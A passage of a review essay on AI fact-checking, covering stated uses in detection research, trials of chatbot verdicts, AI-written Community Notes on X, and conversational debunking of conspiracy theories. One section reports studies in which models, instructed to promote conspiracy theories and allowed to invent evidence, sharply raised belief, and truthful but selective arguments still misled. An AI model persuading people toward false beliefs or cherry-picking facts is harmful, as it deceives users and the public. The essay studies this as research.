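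If the researchers wrote out the use in full, they could discover before collecting any data that a detector that separates fake stories from real ones doesn't measure reach or harm. They would then need to add something to their model or choose another use.

Researchers could test the rewritten version by giving the team the classifier's list on a randomly chosen half of its working days over several months and having it search as usual on the rest. They would compare how long each harmful claim circulated before the team published a correction, and editors who didn't know which method had found a claim would rate its harm. Teams sometimes watch a claim for months before acting, as one did with claims about the drug ivermectin, so the study would have to credit each claim to the day the team first found it. A good result would show only that corrections came out sooner. Testing whether fewer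 people believed the claims would require a separate experiment with readers.

### Objections

Designers often fail to foresee what people will do with a tool, as Factmata's move into brand monitoring shows. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concede this limitation and say that a full account would also look at how companies and governments use the technology. This limits what their study can show about the tools, but it doesn't excuse researchers from stating an intended use, because they can learn something if that use turns out to be wrong.

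Basic research is a harder case, since much of it has no user and doesn't need one. Schlichtkrull and colleagues counted scientific curiosity as a clear purpose, and Chamoun and colleagues say more explicitly that authors who call their aim theoretical are being clear. Authors become vague when they also promise to fight hate or misinformation without explaining how. Chamoun and colleagues follow their own advice by stating that their system is for researchers who want to analyse a field or improve their writing, and that it isn't precise enough for deciding which papers to accept.

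This is a good answer for papers that admit to being basic research. It is less helpful for a dataset like Wang's LIAR, because saying that its users are people who train detectors leaves those people to say what the detectors are for. Authors can also satisfy the first two recommendations just by adding "to assist fact-checkers" to an introduction, whereas testing the tool is much harder to fake.

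The biggest gap is that nobody has measured the harm. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found vague accounts in 56% of papers, but they didn't check whether the tools that came from those papers did worse. The fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* do describe tools that fit their work badly, as we would expect if vagueness does harm. But they also blame cost and poor support for languages other than English, and a better introduction to a paper would fix neither. FEVER is some evidence against harm, since it doesn't specify a user but still led researchers to work on finding evidence, which fact-checkers keep asking for.

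## Whether AI reduces false belief when the user and the use are specified

Schlichtkrull and colleagues want authors to name a user, state a use and test whether it works. Several research groups have run trials in which people read an AI's fact-checks, rated its notes or argued with it. For each trial we can ask who used the system, what they did with it and what the researchers measured. The measurement matters most, because people can call a correction helpful without changing their minds.

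### Two early trials

*Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that Vlachos's group helped build to discuss veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination with people who already had a position. The chatbot gave no verdicts and was meant to make people more understanding of the other side without necessarily changing their view. Five postgraduate students first played the part of the chatbot, using arguments taken mainly from the debating site Kialo, and the researchers then trained a model on some of those conversations. Before and after the chat, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons for their position.

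The average rating rose by 0.35 points after a conversation with a student, 0.22 after one with the trained chatbot, and 0.08 after small talk about holidays with a control chatbot. Only the conversations with students raised it significantly more than the small talk did. The control group had just 50 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the trained chatbot.

The University of Cambridge nonetheless announced that such systems "had a positive effect in opening up people's minds", in an article where Vlachos recommended conversation as a remedy for misinformation. The trial can't show whether he was right, because the researchers never asked participants whether they believed anything false, and no group received a plain correction for comparison. The chatbot was also built on a small model that predates ChatGPT.

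DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested the more familiar idea of giving readers a verdict. They showed 2,159 US participants 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw the headlines alone, some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each one, some could open that fact-check with a click, and some saw fact-checks by humans. The researchers measured discernment:

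discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them, though that difference could be due to chance. They barely changed it when they were optional.

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in those four fell by almost 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9. The human fact-checks had helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT could do little of this because it confirmed so few. It answered from its training, without retrieving evidence.

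### Chatbots that search before they answer

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, used a chatbot with search. It ran on GPT 5.1, which newer models have since surpassed, and began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". One version used left-leaning news outlets and argued from that viewpoint, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets. Both also cited fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

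In two studies, 705 US adults rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot at least one question about each, and rated them again. The average changes were:

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
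| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline. When a chatbot was wrong about a true headline, participants' trust in that headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Participants evidently had trouble telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones, even with sources and explanations.

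The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, where everyone used both versions, participants' trust in a true headline rose less when both the headline and the chatbot seemed politically distant from them. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no such pattern. In the second study, participants chose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. So people may prefer a fact-checker that shares their politics without needing one.

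No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change could come from being asked again. But trust rose or fell with the verdict, which repetition wouldn't explain.

These figures also help explain the earlier failure. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed 15% of true headlines, called 20% false and was uncertain about 65%. If each verdict had moved trust as much as the same verdict did in the first of the 2026 studies, average trust in true headlines would have fallen by nearly half a point. With the second study's figures, it would hardly have changed. A chatbot that confirmed 80% of true headlines and called the rest false would have raised trust by more than half a point on either set of figures. This is a rough calculation across two experiments, but it suggests that better verdicts account for much of the improvement.

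### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, the correction system on the social media platform X, has a different arrangement of users. Volunteers write short notes with sources, other volunteers rate them, and X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm splits each rating into four parts:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

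If mostly left-leaning raters like a note, the last term accounts for their approval and the helpfulness score stays low. The algorithm also pulls that score towards zero when a note has few ratings. AI programs have been able to submit notes too since September 2025, but people still rate them.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these programs for three months from November 2025. Grok-4-fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. Both models are now old. The program posted 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

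Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. In one of Li and Bakker's models, the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 for neutral raters, nearly the same for left-leaning raters and only 0.01 for right-leaning raters. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. But they were also more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the program had failed at claim detection and corrected a joke.

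Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their program could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The timing explanation is convincing, but the AI notes' underlying advantage looks small, since 71% of comparisons were ties when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post.

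X has since largely solved the timing problem for its own program. The publication Indicator put the AI share of displayed notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. It found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer alone produced 52% of displayed notes in June. The writer uses Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. On posts where both it and someone else wrote a note, its note came first 60% of the time. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs X, although the notes and ratings are public.

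AI notes seem mostly to have added to human ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no human-written proposal, and 30% had no AI-written one. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if the June share still held in September, people were writing at most 48% of this larger total, which is about a tenth fewer displayed notes than before AI arrived. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers who see a good AI note feel no need to write another. Some volunteers may also be losing interest.

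Combining AI and human note-writing has so far gone badly. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that Grok drafts and then revises using volunteers' suggestions. Only 1.8% of these notes became visible, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The suggestions did improve the drafts. But the notes attracted a median of only five raters, and 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note, so these posts may have been harder or less interesting cases.

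X may not display an accurate note, whether a person or an AI program wrote it. Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, built an AI program to write notes for the 2026 US midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. People and AI programs both submitted notes, but none got through the rating process. Requiring agreement across political lines makes the displayed notes easier to trust, but it can hold back corrections of the most partisan claims. State and local government websites also often block automated programs, so her bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published.

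### Arguing about conspiracy theories

The clearest measurements of belief come from conversations. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans within days of two shootings, when few facts were available: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people after the first shooting and 1,042 after the second, all of whom held, or seemed to hold, a conspiracy theory about the event. Some discussed the theory with an LLM instructed to change their minds, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and the rest debated with an LLM whether cats or dogs make better companions.

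The first experiment used Gemini Pro 1.5 and the second used Gemini Pro 2.5, both well behind current models. In both experiments, the conversation reduced belief by about 7 points more than the chat about pets did, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, which shows that the conversation did more than deliver information. Because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution and asking people what would change their minds.

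Seven points is a modest change for people whose average belief started in the 60s. The evidence for longer-lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had discussed the theory with the LLM were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden. There was no such effect after the Kirk experiment on beliefs about a later church shooting. The LLM also made a serious mistake in 34 of the Kirk conversations, telling people that he had not been murdered.

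The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an LLM argued for or against it. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Safeguards rarely stopped GPT-4o from promoting the theory when instructed to, and it complied in 97% of conversations.

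The researchers then tried four newer models, all since superseded, and gave them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory instead of promoting it as instructed, so belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three models did not resist it.

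Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect on belief to 4.6 points when it promoted a theory, but barely changed its effect when it argued against one. The remaining effect is a problem for fact-checking because most of the model's individual statements were true. The model selected suggestive facts and left out the context. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had warned that credible evidence can leave people with false beliefs. A system that checks one claim at a time would flag few of these statements.

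In the same experiments, however, when a second conversation corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief in the theory dropped below where it had started. Arguing against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online than arguing for it did.

Participants did much the same thing in both kinds of conversation, which differed mainly in the instructions that someone else had given the model. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' scheme includes that person, the model owner, but their recommendations put more weight on the user. A plan for a persuasive chatbot needs to name both the model owner and the user.

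### Results by use

| Trial and model | User and use | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues, small pre-ChatGPT model | People with a settled view hear the other side | Whether opponents have good reasons | No significant gain over small talk |
| DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 | Readers see a verdict under a headline | Belief in true minus false headlines | No gain |
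| He and colleagues, GPT 5.1 | Readers question a chatbot about a headline | Trust in the headline | Trust generally follows the verdict, right or wrong |
| Li and Bakker, Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini | Volunteers rate notes for readers of X | Rated helpfulness | Better ratings than human notes, fewer displayed |
| Costello and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 and 2.5 | Believers discuss a new conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | About 7 points lower than control |
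| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o and four newer models | Unsure people hear an AI argue for a theory | Belief in the theory | 12 to 23 points higher with standard models, except GPT-5.2 |

A chatbot that searches the web and is usually right helps readers judge headlines better, at least during an experiment. But readers may not choose to use it. When DeVerna and colleagues made the fact-checks optional, about half the participants opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few.

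AI has increased the supply of Community Notes, and volunteers approve of the AI-written ones. Studies of Community Notes in general, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fall by 46% once a post has a note, and that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. AI notes that appear sooner should limit spread at least as well, but the trials of AI writers did not measure spread or what readers believed afterwards.

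The best evidence that AI reduces false belief is for conversation with a chatbot, because the experiments on the two shootings had proper control groups and measured belief directly. But these conversations worked on people who had signed up for a study and agreed to talk, and someone sure of a conspiracy theory has little reason to open a chatbot designed to change their mind.

The table doesn't include professional fact-checkers, the users whom authors name most often. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. Two were about misinformation, and others covered subjects such as medical diagnosis. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. Having a person and the AI judge each case separately, and calling in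 a second person if they disagreed, raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over giving people the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A newsroom could try this method by hiding the software's verdict until the fact-checker had reached one.
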